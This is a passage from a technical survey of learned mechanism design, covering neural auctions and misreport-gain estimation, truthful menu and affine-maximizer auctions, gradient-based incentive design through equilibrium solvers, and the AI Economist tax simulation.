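*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, January 2026) checked how much this matters for RegretNet and three later systems. ALGnet trains the auction against a second network that learns to misreport. RegretFormer uses attention layers, the building blocks of language models, and lets the designer cap the gain from misreporting as a share of revenue. CITransNet also uses attention, and takes in public information about the bidders and items. Each system's creators had tested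 it with a different search.

| System | Step size | Random starts | Steps per start |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| ALGnet | 0.001 | 300 | 300 |
| RegretFormer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| CITransNet | 0.001 | 100 | 200 |

You et al. applied three of these searches to each of three systems in auctions with three bidders and ten items. They left out CITransNet because its values follow a different distribution. The table shows the average misreport gain.

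| Auction | RegretNet's search | ALGnet's search | RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

RegretFormer's measured gain rose about 28-fold, from 0.00517 to 0.144, when the search used ALGnet's settings. The smaller step size probably matters most, because large steps can jump over a narrow range of profitable bids. Using more random starts doesn't explain most of the increase, since RegretNet's search used even more and found only 0.011. But ALGnet's search was the weakest of the three on the other two auctions, where 300 small steps apparently didn't get far enough. A designer who relies on one standard test could therefore easily miss a serious problem.

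Longer searches found larger gains but took much more time. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, a search with 300 starts and 100 steps found a gain of 0.00015 in 3 hours. With 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps, the estimate levelled off at 0.00524, about 35 times as much, after 216.9 hours. Most of the improvement came from taking more steps, since a search with 300 starts and 1,000 steps found 0.0051 in 31 hours. ALGnet's own search found roughly half the final value in about 9 hours, more than the 3-hour search did.

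You et al. also found a way to show, with little computation, that an estimate of a bidder's gain from lying is too low. They let the bidder lie about one item at a time and try 1,000 evenly spaced bids for it. With ten items this takes 10,000 trials per bidder, whereas trying every combination would take $10^{30}$. The largest gain found this way is a lower bound on the most the bidder could gain by lying. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the lower bound was 0.00217, above the 0.00156 that ALGnet's own search had found.

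Their improved search starts from these single-item lies, separately and combined, and then applies gradient ascent. In small auctions, where trying every combination on the grid is possible, it came within about 3% of the exhaustive result. For the five-bidder ALGnet auction, it found a gain of 0.00525 in 1.2 hours, matching the search that took 216.9 hours. The next table compares the gains it found with those from each system's own settings.

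| Auction | Bidders and items | Original search | Improved search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| RegretNet | 5 and 10 | 0.00472 | 0.00525 |
| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| CITransNet | 3 and 10 | 0.00024 | 0.00482 |
| RegretFormer | 2 and 2 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

RegretNet's results mostly hold up, probably because its creators tested it thoroughly. In the largest RegretFormer auction, however, a bidder's gain from lying was about 71 times the original estimate. Revenue was 6.18, or about 2.06 per bidder, so this gain was about 18% of the average payment. A stricter limit during training didn't solve the problem. With two bidders and two items, a limit ten times as strict lowered the original estimate to 0.00004, but the improved search still found a gain of 0.018.

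In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, which introduced RegretFormer, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) had looked for this kind of error because they suspected that the system's high revenue might come from underestimated gains from lying. They tried the lies that the search had found for other networks on RegretFormer and saw no sign of a problem. However, all these lies came from the same kind of gradient search, so the check could not reveal a weakness that the searches shared.

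The improved estimates also come from a search, so the true gains from dishonest bidding may be higher. The stronger test found little additional gain in RegretNet's auctions, but this does not prove that they are nearly truthful.

### Auctions that are truthful by construction

A designer can avoid the search for lies by considering only rules under which lying never helps a bidder. With one bidder, every truthful auction is equivalent to a menu offered by the seller. Each option on the menu is a set of items (or a chance of getting them) and a price, and the auction picks the option that is best for the bidder according to their reported values. A lie cannot get the bidder a better option, because the menu is the same whatever they report.

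RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, learns the menu by gradient descent. During training it blends the options so that a small change in price has a gradual effect, and afterwards it picks the single option that is best for the bidder. For two items with uniform values, the best menu charges 2/3 for either item and about 0.862 for both. A bidder with values of 0.8 and 0.1 buys only the first item, because this leaves a surplus of 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the pair. For some distributions, researchers have proved that the menus such networks learned are optimal.

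With several bidders, the menus have to fit together, because two bidders can't both take the same item. Affine maximizer auctions, a generalization of VCG, solve this by choosing from one list of allocations for everyone. Each bidder $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and each allocation $a$ has a boost $c_a$, and the auction selects the allocation with the highest

$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(a)+c_a.$$

Each bidder pays the loss that their presence causes in the rest of this sum, divided by their own weight $w_i$. An honest bidder's payoff is then the whole sum divided by $w_i$, minus an amount their bid can't affect. Bidders therefore want the auction to maximize the sum computed from their true values, which it does if they bid honestly. With one item, equal weights and a boost of 0.5 for keeping the item, this is the second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5.

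*Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) trains the boosts and allocations together and allows randomized allocations. With two bidders and two items, the auction earned 0.868, compared with 0.833 for selling the items separately and 0.839 for selling them as a bundle. It used at most ten of the 4,096 allocations it started with, few enough for a seller to print the rules on a page. With three bidders and ten items, it earned 5.345, compared with 5.31 for separate sales and 5.541 for RegretNet. With five bidders and ten items, several training runs earned no more than separate sales.

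The lower revenue comes partly from restricting the rules to affine maximizers. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that these are the only truthful rules when there are three or more outcomes and bidders can attach any value, positive or negative, to each. In most auctions, however, bidders care only about what they themselves receive and never object to receiving more, so other truthful rules exist, and some of them earn more. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) extends affine maximizers with payments that use the correlation between bidders' values.

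*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) returns to menus, using a network to give each bidder a separate menu that depends only on the other bidders' bids. Each bidder gets their favourite option. Every truthful auction can take this form, so in principle a large enough network could learn the best one. But two bidders, Anna and Beth, may choose the same item. Reducing their shares afterwards would make lying profitable again, because Anna's bid affects Beth's menu, and Beth's choice would then affect what Anna receives.

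GemNet prevents clashes in two stages. During training, it penalizes menus that lead to clashes, which makes them rare. After training, it goes through a grid of possible values and raises some prices so that each bidder prefers an option that is still available. An integer program (a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) finds the smallest price changes that work. The changes include a safety margin, based on a limit to how fast the network's outputs can vary, so that no clash can occur between grid points either. A bidder's own bid affects neither their menu nor the price changes to it, so the final auction is exactly truthful.

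The table shows the revenues that Wang and colleagues report for uniform values. AMenuNet is a later affine maximizer that uses attention layers. The last row gives the better of the RegretNet and RegretFormer results.

| Auction | Truthful? | 2 bidders, 2 items | 2 bidders, 5 items | 3 bidders, 3 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Yes | 0.667 | 1.667 | 1.499 |
| Separate sales with reserves | Yes | 0.833 | 2.083 | 1.592 |
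| AMenuNet | Yes | 0.863 | 2.277 | 1.632 |
| GemNet | Yes | 0.878 | 2.310 | 1.675 |
| RegretNet or RegretFormer | Approximately | 0.908 | 2.437 | 1.681 |

GemNet earns 1% to 3% more than AMenuNet in these settings but needs a lot of computation. It must solve a separate integer program for each grid point of the other bidders' values, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with bidders and items. With two bidders and two items, the basic version solves 10,000 programs that take almost three hours each on average. Shortcuts that rely on the trained network being nearly free of clashes cut this to about 3,500 programs of one second each. Wang and colleagues' largest tests had up to eight bidders or ten items, far fewer than many online advertising markets have.

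### Certificates

The revenue of any truthful auction is a lower limit on the best revenue that truthful auctions can achieve. Jiang and colleagues calculated upper limits. They start from the linear program for a grid of values and attach a non-negative weight to each constraint against lying. Any set of weights that satisfies a balance condition gives an upper limit on the revenue of every truthful auction. A neural network outputs weights that always satisfy this condition, and training lowers the limit. For uniformly distributed values, they proved that a limit from a coarse grid can be converted into one for continuous values. For other distributions, they proved only that the limits become valid as the grid gets finer.

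With two bidders and two items, the limit is within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue, so the best truthful auction earns between 0.878 and about 0.894. With three bidders and two items, the gap is 3.7%. Requiring exact truthfulness therefore reduces revenue only slightly in these small auctions. RegretFormer's 0.908 is above the limit, so at least some of its advantage must come from giving bidders an incentive to lie. This is consistent with the large hidden gains that You and colleagues found for RegretFormer in the same setting.

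Researchers can also certify an existing network by calculating the gain from lying exactly, as Michael Curry and colleagues did in 2020 with integer programs instead of gradient search. Kong and colleagues observe that such verification scales poorly, and that building truthfulness into the network can reduce revenue. They instead inspect a trained network, CITransNet. They break its internal signals into 512 features, at most 32 of which are active at once for any bidder and item, then strengthen or weaken one feature at a time and measure the effect on revenue, payments and the gain from lying. This may help explain why lying benefits a bidder in a particular auction, but it can't certify that lying never does, because it still measures the gains by numerical search.

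All these guarantees assume that bidders act alone and that the model of their values is right. Experiments are needed to show whether people or language models bid honestly when it is best for them. Truthfulness is also enough only when the rules determine the outcome from what the players report. Workers choose how hard to work and drivers choose their routes, whatever they report, so a designer who sets wages or tolls still has to predict an equilibrium. If a neural network makes that prediction, its errors can mislead the designer, just as a search that misses profitable lies can.

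## Training a rule designer with gradients through the players' response

When no rule gives every player a dominant action, the designer has to predict an equilibrium and work out how to improve it. Trying settings one by one is slow because each one creates a new game to solve. A gradient shows how fast the designer's loss changes with each adjustable number in the rules, so the designer can adjust thousands of them at once. RegretNet also learns from gradients, but it assumes honest bids, so its training doesn't need to calculate how an equilibrium changes with the rules.

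### The hard term in the chain rule

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the rules $\theta$ directly, for example through the cost of payments, and also through the equilibrium $\sigma^*$. The rules set the payoffs $u$, and the payoffs determine the equilibrium. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\sigma^*}\,\frac{d\sigma^*}{du}\,\frac{du}{d\theta}.$$

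The designer chose the loss and the rules, so every factor is easy to calculate except $d\sigma^*/du$, which describes how the equilibrium shifts when the payoffs change.

*Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* uses a market of polluting firms as a test case, and a version with two firms is small enough to solve by hand. Firm $i$ produces $a_i$ units at no cost and pays a tax of $\theta$ on each. The price is $12-a_1-a_2$, so an extra unit changes the firm's profit by

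$$v_i=12-\theta-2a_i-a_j.$$

At the equilibrium both $v_1$ and $v_2$ are zero, which means that each firm produces $(12-\theta)/3$.

Suppose each unit also does 6 worth of damage. If total output is $Q$, welfare is $12Q-Q^2/2-6Q$, where the first two terms are the value of the goods to buyers. The tax drops out because the government receives what the firms pay. With no tax, $Q$ is 8, and one more unit changes welfare by $12-8-6=-2$. Each unit of tax lowers total output by 2/3, so welfare at first rises by 4/3 per unit of tax. This rate falls to zero at a tax of 3.

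### Implicit differentiation and unrolling

Most games have no formula like $(12-\theta)/3$. Implicit differentiation gets the slope from the equilibrium conditions alone. Since $v$ is zero at the equilibrium before and after a small change in the tax, its total change must be zero:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial a}\,\frac{da^*}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial v}{\partial\theta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{da^*}{d\theta}=-\Big[\frac{\partial v}{\partial a}\Big]^{-1}\frac{\partial v}{\partial\theta}.$$

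For the two firms,

$$\frac{da^*}{d\theta}=-\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1/3\\-1/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The designer can find the equilibrium by any method. The computationally demanding step is solving a system of equations with as many unknowns as the players have strategy variables.

Unrolling instead treats the players' learning as one long calculation and differentiates every step. Suppose the firms start with equal outputs, and each repeatedly adds $0.2\,v_i$ to its own. Each output $a$ then becomes $0.4a+0.2(12-\theta)$, and its slope $d$ with respect to the tax becomes $0.4d-0.2$. Starting from zero, the slope goes to −0.2, −0.28, −0.312 and so on, and after five steps it is within about 1% of the right answer, −1/3. A computer usually has to store all the steps to work backwards through them, which takes a lot of memory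 when the players learn slowly.

Stopping the differentiation early saves memory but can lead to the wrong rules. Suppose the designer wants to maximize tax revenue, $\theta Q$. The best tax is 6, which raises 24. A designer who solves for the equilibrium but differentiates only the last learning step will calculate that a unit of tax lowers total output by 0.4 instead of 0.67. The calculated slope of revenue then reaches zero at a tax of 7.5, which raises only 22.5.

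In *What Game Are We Playing?*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) built an early game solver of this kind to infer unknown payoffs from observed play. In *End-to-End Learning and Intervention in Games*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to a wide class of games with continuous strategies and used it to choose interventions. They tested both methods on Braess's paradox, in which widening a road can make everyone's journey slower. The two methods and a direct numerical check gave the same slope of total travel time with respect to the road's capacity. The paradox appeared only at intermediate traffic levels.

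Li and colleagues' toll experiment shows how much the results depend on the model of the players. With the travellers' true costs, the best tolls on driving cut total travel time by 10.2% and raised the cost of crowding on public transport by 15%, the most the designer allowed. They then estimated the travellers' costs from traffic data under four training settings and designed tolls for each estimate. In the worst case, the tolls raised the cost of crowding by 261%.

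### Why both methods usually need a single equilibrium

Implicit differentiation works only if the matrix $\partial v/\partial a$ has an inverse. The usual guarantee is strong monotonicity, which Wang defines for a function $F$ by

$$(x-y)^{\top}\big(F(x)-F(y)\big)\ge c\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2\quad\text{for some } c>0 \text{ and all } x,y.$$

In the two-firm market, $F=-v$ satisfies this with $c=1$. Under this condition, when the firms' outputs move away from the equilibrium, their incentives push them back. So there can be only one equilibrium, and it changes smoothly with the tax.

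The stag hunt isn't monotone. Implicit differentiation at its mixed equilibrium gives a slope of −1, so each unit of subsidy for Stag lowers the equilibrium probability of Stag by one unit. This slope is correct, but most learners move away from that equilibrium. Unrolling from a start near Hare gives a slope close to zero, because the hunters still return to Hare under a small subsidy. The designer can't tell from either slope that play will jump to Stag once the subsidy passes 0.75.

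Unrolling can handle a milder kind of ambiguity. In traffic models, the equilibrium often fixes the number of cars on each road but not which drivers take which route. The matrix then has no inverse, but unrolling can still differentiate the solution that the learning steps reach. Li and colleagues prove that implicit differentiation and unrolling agree when the game is strongly monotone near the equilibrium, in which case the implicit method requires less computation.

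### Changing the rules before the players settle

Both methods normally solve the game again after every change to the rules. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* avoids this by having the players and the designer each take one step at a time. The designer computes its gradient with the implicit formula, using the players' current strategies in place of the equilibrium. This gradient is wrong at first, but if the process settles, the strategies are at equilibrium and the gradient is correct.

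For the method to settle, the players' steps have to shrink more slowly than the designer's, so that the players can catch up with the changing rules. The squared distance from the best rules then shrinks like $k^{-2/3}$ after $k$ steps if strategies are unrestricted numbers, but the guarantee is only $k^{-2/7}$ if they are probabilities. After 1,000 steps, that is a factor of 100 in the first case and about 7 in the second. An action whose probability gets too close to zero may not recover, so when strategies are probabilities, the method mixes in a small, shrinking amount of random choice. Without it, a test that set tolls on 20 roads in the Sioux Falls network failed after a few iterations.

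The saving in computing time was large in a test that set pollution taxes for 100 firms.

| Method | Iterations | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the game, then unroll | 519 | 71.6 seconds |
| Solve the game, then differentiate implicitly | 626 | 11.3 seconds |
| Move designer and players together | 813 | 2.1 seconds |

The proof assumes that the game has a single, strongly stable equilibrium and that the designer's problem has a single best solution. If the game has several isolated equilibria, the method follows whichever one the players approach as they learn.

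### Designing for learning itself

A designer who doesn't expect the players to reach equilibrium can differentiate the learning they will actually do. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, looked one step ahead. Their designer hands out rewards and penalties and wants to maximize the players' total payoff $V$, not counting its own payments. The payments therefore matter only through the players' next update. If player $i$ has strategy $x_i$, step size $\eta_i$ and payoff $V_i^{\text{tot}}$ including payments, the designer's gradient is approximately

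$$\sum_i\eta_i\left(\frac{\partial^2V_i^{\text{tot}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}.$$

The second derivative measures how the payments change the direction in which player $i$ learns. Following the gradient adjusts the payments so that each player learns to move towards strategies that are better for the group.

Baumann and colleagues tried this on three games between two learners who each started with a 25% chance of cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant but both players do better if both cooperate. In chicken, each player wants to defect only if the other cooperates. The table shows how often both players cooperated at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

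| Game | No designer | With designer | After the designer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The stag hunt is the only game in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so it is the only one where the designer can safely stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer first learned to reward cooperation. Once cooperation was common, punishing the rare defections required smaller payments than rewarding cooperation, and the payments fell towards zero. These results depend on accurate gradients. When the designer had to estimate them from samples of play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61%.

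Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, extended the horizon beyond one step. They scored the designer on its total return while players learned from random starting strategies, and differentiated through all the players' learning steps. In one game, four players decide how much money to put into a fund that grows by 60%, and the designer decides how to divide it. If everyone gets an equal share, a player who contributes 1 gets back only 0.4, so selfish players keep their money. The learned rule produced higher welfare than equal, random or proportional sharing. It also did better in a test with 236 groups of people, although the researchers discarded 39% of the responses because of dropouts.

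This approach doesn't need a unique equilibrium, because the learning steps select one. But the designed rule may work only for the learning process that the designer simulated. Balaguer and colleagues also have a version for designers who don't have access to the players' internal workings. It makes small random changes to the rule, runs the whole learning process for each, and moves the rule towards the changes that worked best. This version performed about as well in two-player games but needed 256 runs for every update.

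### Many players

Unrolling the learning of a million drivers one by one is impractical. If the drivers are interchangeable, the designer can instead track what share of them is in each situation and takes each action. Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, proved that the error from this approximation is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ players, provided that payoffs and movements between situations change smoothly with the shares. Going from 100 players to 10,000 makes the error bound ten times smaller. The bound covers both what a player could gain by deviating and the designer's objective. Auctions aren't smooth, since a tiny change in a bid can decide who wins, but they proved the same rate for a class of repeated auctions.

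Their algorithm unrolls $T$ learning steps using memory proportional to $\sqrt T$ rather than $T$. Such a saving usually comes from storing only some of the steps and recomputing the rest when needed. In tests, the learned auction rules earned substantially more than first-price auctions. The method differentiates whatever the learning steps reach and has no rule for choosing between equilibria. Its guarantee requires enough randomness in the players' choices for those steps to converge.

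A designer may also face people who don't affect one another. On a ride-sharing platform, each passenger might plan trips alone while the platform cares about their combined behaviour. Even without a game between them, passengers may each have several equally good plans, so the platform still can't be sure what they will do. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) lets the designer choose the bonuses and everyone's plans together, provided that each person's plan is as good for them as any other available under those bonuses. This avoids inverting a matrix, and the algorithm provably converges to a point where small changes no longer help. But it optimistically assumes that indifferent people choose the plan the designer prefers. A designer could guard against other choices by paying slightly more to break the ties.

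### Deep Incentive Design

Thoma and colleagues address the problem of several equilibria by changing what the designer predicts. The Nash equilibria of a game can form separate pieces that appear or vanish as the payoffs change, so there is often no smooth path to follow. The $\varepsilon$-correlated and $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibria form a single convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is another. The boundaries of this set also depend linearly on the payoffs. From the set, Thoma and colleagues select the distribution with the highest entropy,

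$$H(\sigma)=-\sum_a\sigma(a)\log\sigma(a),$$

which is the most random one. A convex set contains exactly one such point.

The selected point moves smoothly enough only if $\varepsilon$ is above zero. Take a single player choosing between actions A and B, where A earns $g$ more. At $\varepsilon=0$ the player always chooses A if $g$ is positive and always chooses B if it is negative. At $g=0$ the prediction therefore jumps, and everywhere else its slope is zero. With a positive $\varepsilon$, the expected loss from choosing B must be at most $\varepsilon$, so for positive $g$ the most random choice gives B the probability

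$$\min\!\Big(\tfrac12,\;\frac{\varepsilon}{g}\Big).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the value that Thoma and colleagues use, B has a probability of 50% up to $g=0.02$, 25% at $g=0.04$ and 1% at $g=1$. The prediction no longer jumps. It has a kink at $g=0.02$, but a computer will almost never evaluate it at exactly that point.

Solving for this point exactly, and differentiating the solution, is too slow to repeat millions of times in large games. Thoma and colleagues use an equilibrium solver network instead, a design that Luke Marris and colleagues introduced in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (2022). For coarse correlated equilibrium, the network reads the payoffs and outputs a price $\alpha_i(b)\ge0$ for each action $b$ to which player $i$ could deviate. The predicted distribution is then

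$$\sigma(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_{i,b}\alpha_i(b)\,\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\Big),$$

which makes joint actions less likely if the players would gain by leaving them. With the right prices, this is the maximum-entropy equilibrium. The network learns the prices by minimizing a function of the payoffs and prices, so nobody has to solve the training games first.

A second network, the generator, takes a description of a case, such as a firm's workers and projects, and outputs the payments or taxes that define the game. The solver network then predicts how the players will respond. Training backpropagates the designer's loss through the solver to update the generator, while the solver's weights stay frozen. A trained generator handles a new case in one pass, whereas earlier methods had to run again for each one.

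Both networks treat the labels of players and actions as arbitrary, so swapping two rows of the payoff table swaps the output in the same way. Each layer ensures this by combining every entry with totals over its row, its column and the players, using the same weights everywhere. What a network learns from one 16-by-16 game therefore also applies to about $10^{27}$ relabelled copies. The number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the game, so one network can handle games from 2-by-2 to 16-by-16.

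### A contract for two siblings

Thoma and colleagues illustrate contract design with a father who wants Alice and Bob to put up a Christmas tree. If both help, the tree goes up. If only one does, it is equally likely to go up or burn down. If neither helps, there is no tree. The father can see the result but not who helped, so the payments he promises can depend only on the result.

Suppose a standing tree is worth 8 to the father, a burnt one −8 and no tree 0. Helping costs each child 1, and the father promises each child $w$ if the tree stands. Whatever the other child does, helping adds 1/2 to the probability that the tree stands, so a child gains $w/2-1$ by helping. At an exact equilibrium, neither child helps when $w$ is below 2, and both help when it is above 2. The best promise is just over 2 each, which leaves the father with nearly 4.

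Under the exact prediction, a small promise has no effect on the children, so there is no slope to follow. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ there is a slope, but at first it points the wrong way. When the father promises nothing, each child helps with probability 0.01. Per unit of promise, the first small increase adds about 0.0008 to what he expects from the tree and 0.02 to what he expects to pay, so following the slope would lead him to promise nothing. Thoma and colleagues ignored the cost of payments at the start of training and raised its weight gradually over 500,000 steps, so that the generator would not settle on empty contracts.

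Relaxing the equilibrium also changes the best contract. The father should now promise about 2.33, because at just over 2 the children are nearly indifferent and each is predicted to help only about half the time. He expects to keep 2.68 instead of nearly 4. Good contracts often leave players close to indifference, so even a small $\varepsilon$ can matter a lot.

### Results under the solver network and an exact solver

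Thoma and colleagues trained generators for three tasks, all with two players. In contract design, workers have random costs, each combination of actions leads to a random result, and the employer values each result between −5 and 5. In scheduling, each player sends a job to one of up to 12 machines. If both choose the same machine, the jobs run in random order. The designer uses taxes to make the last job finish sooner. Suppose each job takes 1 hour on machine A and 1.6 hours on machine B. Both players choose A, where each expects their job to finish after 1.5 hours, and the last job finishes after 2 hours. A tax on sharing A worth slightly more than 0.1 hours makes one player move to B, and the last job finishes after 1.6 hours.

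The third task is the inverse problem. Given a target distribution over joint actions, the generator has to output a game whose maximum-entropy equilibrium matches it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch and is zero for a perfect match. The uniform distribution has an average divergence of 0.400.

Thoma and colleagues evaluated every design twice, once with the solver network used in training and once with an exact solver. The percentages in the table are the share of designs that left the designer at least as well off as with no intervention. The last column shows the results of a local search that started from the generator's design.

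| Task | Equilibrium | Solver network | Exact solver | Exact solver, after local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: employer's gain | Correlated | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) | 0.29 (93%) |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) | 0.52 (97%) |
| Scheduling: time saved | Correlated | 0.339 (88%) | 0.096 (57%) | 0.352 (75%) |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.211 (99%) | 0.050 (84%) | 0.077 (97%) |
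| Inverse problem: divergence | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |

Under correlated equilibrium, contracts lost four fifths of their apparent gain, and almost half of them made the employer worse off. Scheduling lost more than 70% of its gain under either type of equilibrium. The inverse results also got worse but remained far better than the uniform distribution.

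The generator probably learned to exploit the solver's mistakes, as Thoma and colleagues suggest. A contract can score well in training because it improves the workers' behaviour or because the solver network mispredicts it, and the gradient favours both equally. The solver was trained on randomly drawn games, but the generator keeps changing its games to raise the score, which can produce games on which the solver is unreliable. The solver's slopes are another source of error, because they were never checked against exact ones during training. The larger loss for contracts under correlated equilibrium may be due to the number of conditions the solver has to handle, which is 480 in a 16-by-16 game, compared with at most 32 for coarse correlated equilibrium.

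Thoma and colleagues propose continuing to train the solver on the generator's games. This should correct the mistakes the generator now exploits, but it could also introduce new ones, and they have not yet tested it. A simpler precaution, already available for games this small, is to solve the final game exactly and drop any design that does worse than no intervention. Local search is also promising. In contract design, about 400 trial adjustments raised the exact gain from 0.05 to 0.29, so the generator's designs are useful starting points even when they perform poorly.

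### Limits of scale and of the maximum-entropy assumption

The computation grows in proportion to the number of joint actions, which is about a trillion for ten players with 16 actions each. Thoma and colleagues suggest using games with compact descriptions, such as those in which players interact only in pairs. The mean-field method already handles far more players, but only if they are interchangeable.

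Larger networks would not remove the assumption that players choose the most random equilibrium. Thoma and colleagues defend it as cautious, since it never gives the designer the most optimistic prediction for a contract. In the stag hunt, however, a village that followed the slope under this assumption would, oddly, start by taxing Stag, as it would with the logit prediction. With no subsidy and $\varepsilon=0$, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium has both hunters choosing Stag 43% of the time, both choosing Hare 28% of the time, and one choosing each otherwise, for an expected catch worth 1.5. A subsidy of 0.25 lowers the expected catch to 1.25, while a tax of 0.1 on Stag raises it to 1.62.

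No-regret learners offer little support for the assumption, since their average play may end up anywhere in the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A mediator could recommend the maximum-entropy distribution, but could usually recommend a better equilibrium instead. Without a mediator, the designer can at least measure how much the assumption matters for a fixed design by solving two linear programs, which give the best and worst expected results over the whole set.

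## Searching for rules by simulating the players

Gradient methods work only if the designer can differentiate the players' response, and many simulations don't allow this. If simulated workers walk around a map, trade and build houses, no formula links the tax rates to their final incomes. The designer can instead propose some rules, let simulated players learn under them, score the outcome and revise the rules. This trial-and-error search needs only the score, so the designer can choose any objective and any rules that a program can run. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each score may take a full training run.

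The players usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to higher rewards. In two-level reinforcement learning, the designer learns the same way. Its action is to choose the rules, and its reward is the score.

### The AI Economist

The best-known example is a system for setting income taxes, which *The AI Economist* (2020) introduced. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) describe it more fully in a second paper titled *The AI Economist*. Its simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, has 4 or 10 workers on a grid. They collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses from one unit of each. A house pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action costs some labour, and a worker with $C$ coins who has done $L$ units of labour has a payoff of

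$$\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L,\qquad \eta=0.23.$$

A higher $\eta$ means extra coins lose their value faster as a worker gets richer. Without being told to specialize, skilled builders learn to buy materials, and the others learn to gather and sell them.

A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the designer sets a tax rate, in multiples of 5%, for each of seven income brackets, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. Everyone receives an equal share of the revenue. The designer observes the players' trades and incomes but not their skills.

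One of the two objectives multiplies total income by an equality index, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Two workers with 30 and 10 coins have an equality index of 0.5, so the score is $0.5\times40=20$. If taxes left them with 15 each, the score would be 30, even though total income had fallen by a quarter. The other objective is an average of the workers' payoffs that gives more weight to those with low incomes.

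Training has two phases. In the first, the workers learn without taxes for tens of millions of steps while the penalty for labour gradually rises to its full level. Many actions require labour and few earn anything, so workers who faced the full penalty immediately might learn to do nothing. In the second phase, which lasts a billion steps, the designer sets taxes and everyone keeps learning. At first no rate can exceed 10%, and this limit rises over 27 million steps. The designer also receives a bonus for choosing rates at random, which shrinks over 50 million steps. The workers therefore experience many tax schedules before the designer settles on one.

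The main benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001 for economies in which each person makes a single decision about how much to work. The tax rate on an extra coin at income $z$ is

$$\tau(z)=\frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

Here $G(z)$ is the weight the designer gives to people who earn more than $z$, and $a(z)$ measures how many people earn about $z$ compared with how many earn more. The elasticity $e(z)$ is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. If $G=0.25$ and $a=1.5$, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 36%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 14%.

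The AI Economist learned nearly the same schedule as the formula in a one-step economy with 100 workers, where the formula is optimal. In the main Gather-Trade-Build map with four workers, it beat the formula by 8% on the payoff objective and 12% on equality times income. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The 2020 paper had reported a 16% gain on the trade-off between equality and productivity.

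The benchmark for these gains was well tuned. A standard regression on the workers' incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but Zheng and colleagues tried many values in the formula and used the one that worked best, about 3. They attribute much of this difference to trade. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. But in the simulation, when the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone. Prices then fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, even though their incomes are too low for them to pay that rate.

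The learned schedule was neither progressive nor regressive. Its highest rates applied between 39 and 160 coins, with low rates just below and above that range. The workers learned to exploit this by earning a lot in some years and little in others. If the rate were 50% between 39 and 160 coins and zero elsewhere, a worker who earned 160 coins in each of two years would pay 121 in total, while one who earned 320 in the first year and nothing in the second would pay 60.5. The designer's gains over the formula include the effect of this behaviour.

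Tax policies found by simulation don't account for anything the simulated workers could not do. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in the journal version of *The AI Economist*, point out that their simulated workers cannot hide income, and warn against applying the results to real economies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax policies depends on both the chosen measure of welfare and the actions the simulation allows.

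### Why a finished training run may not be an equilibrium

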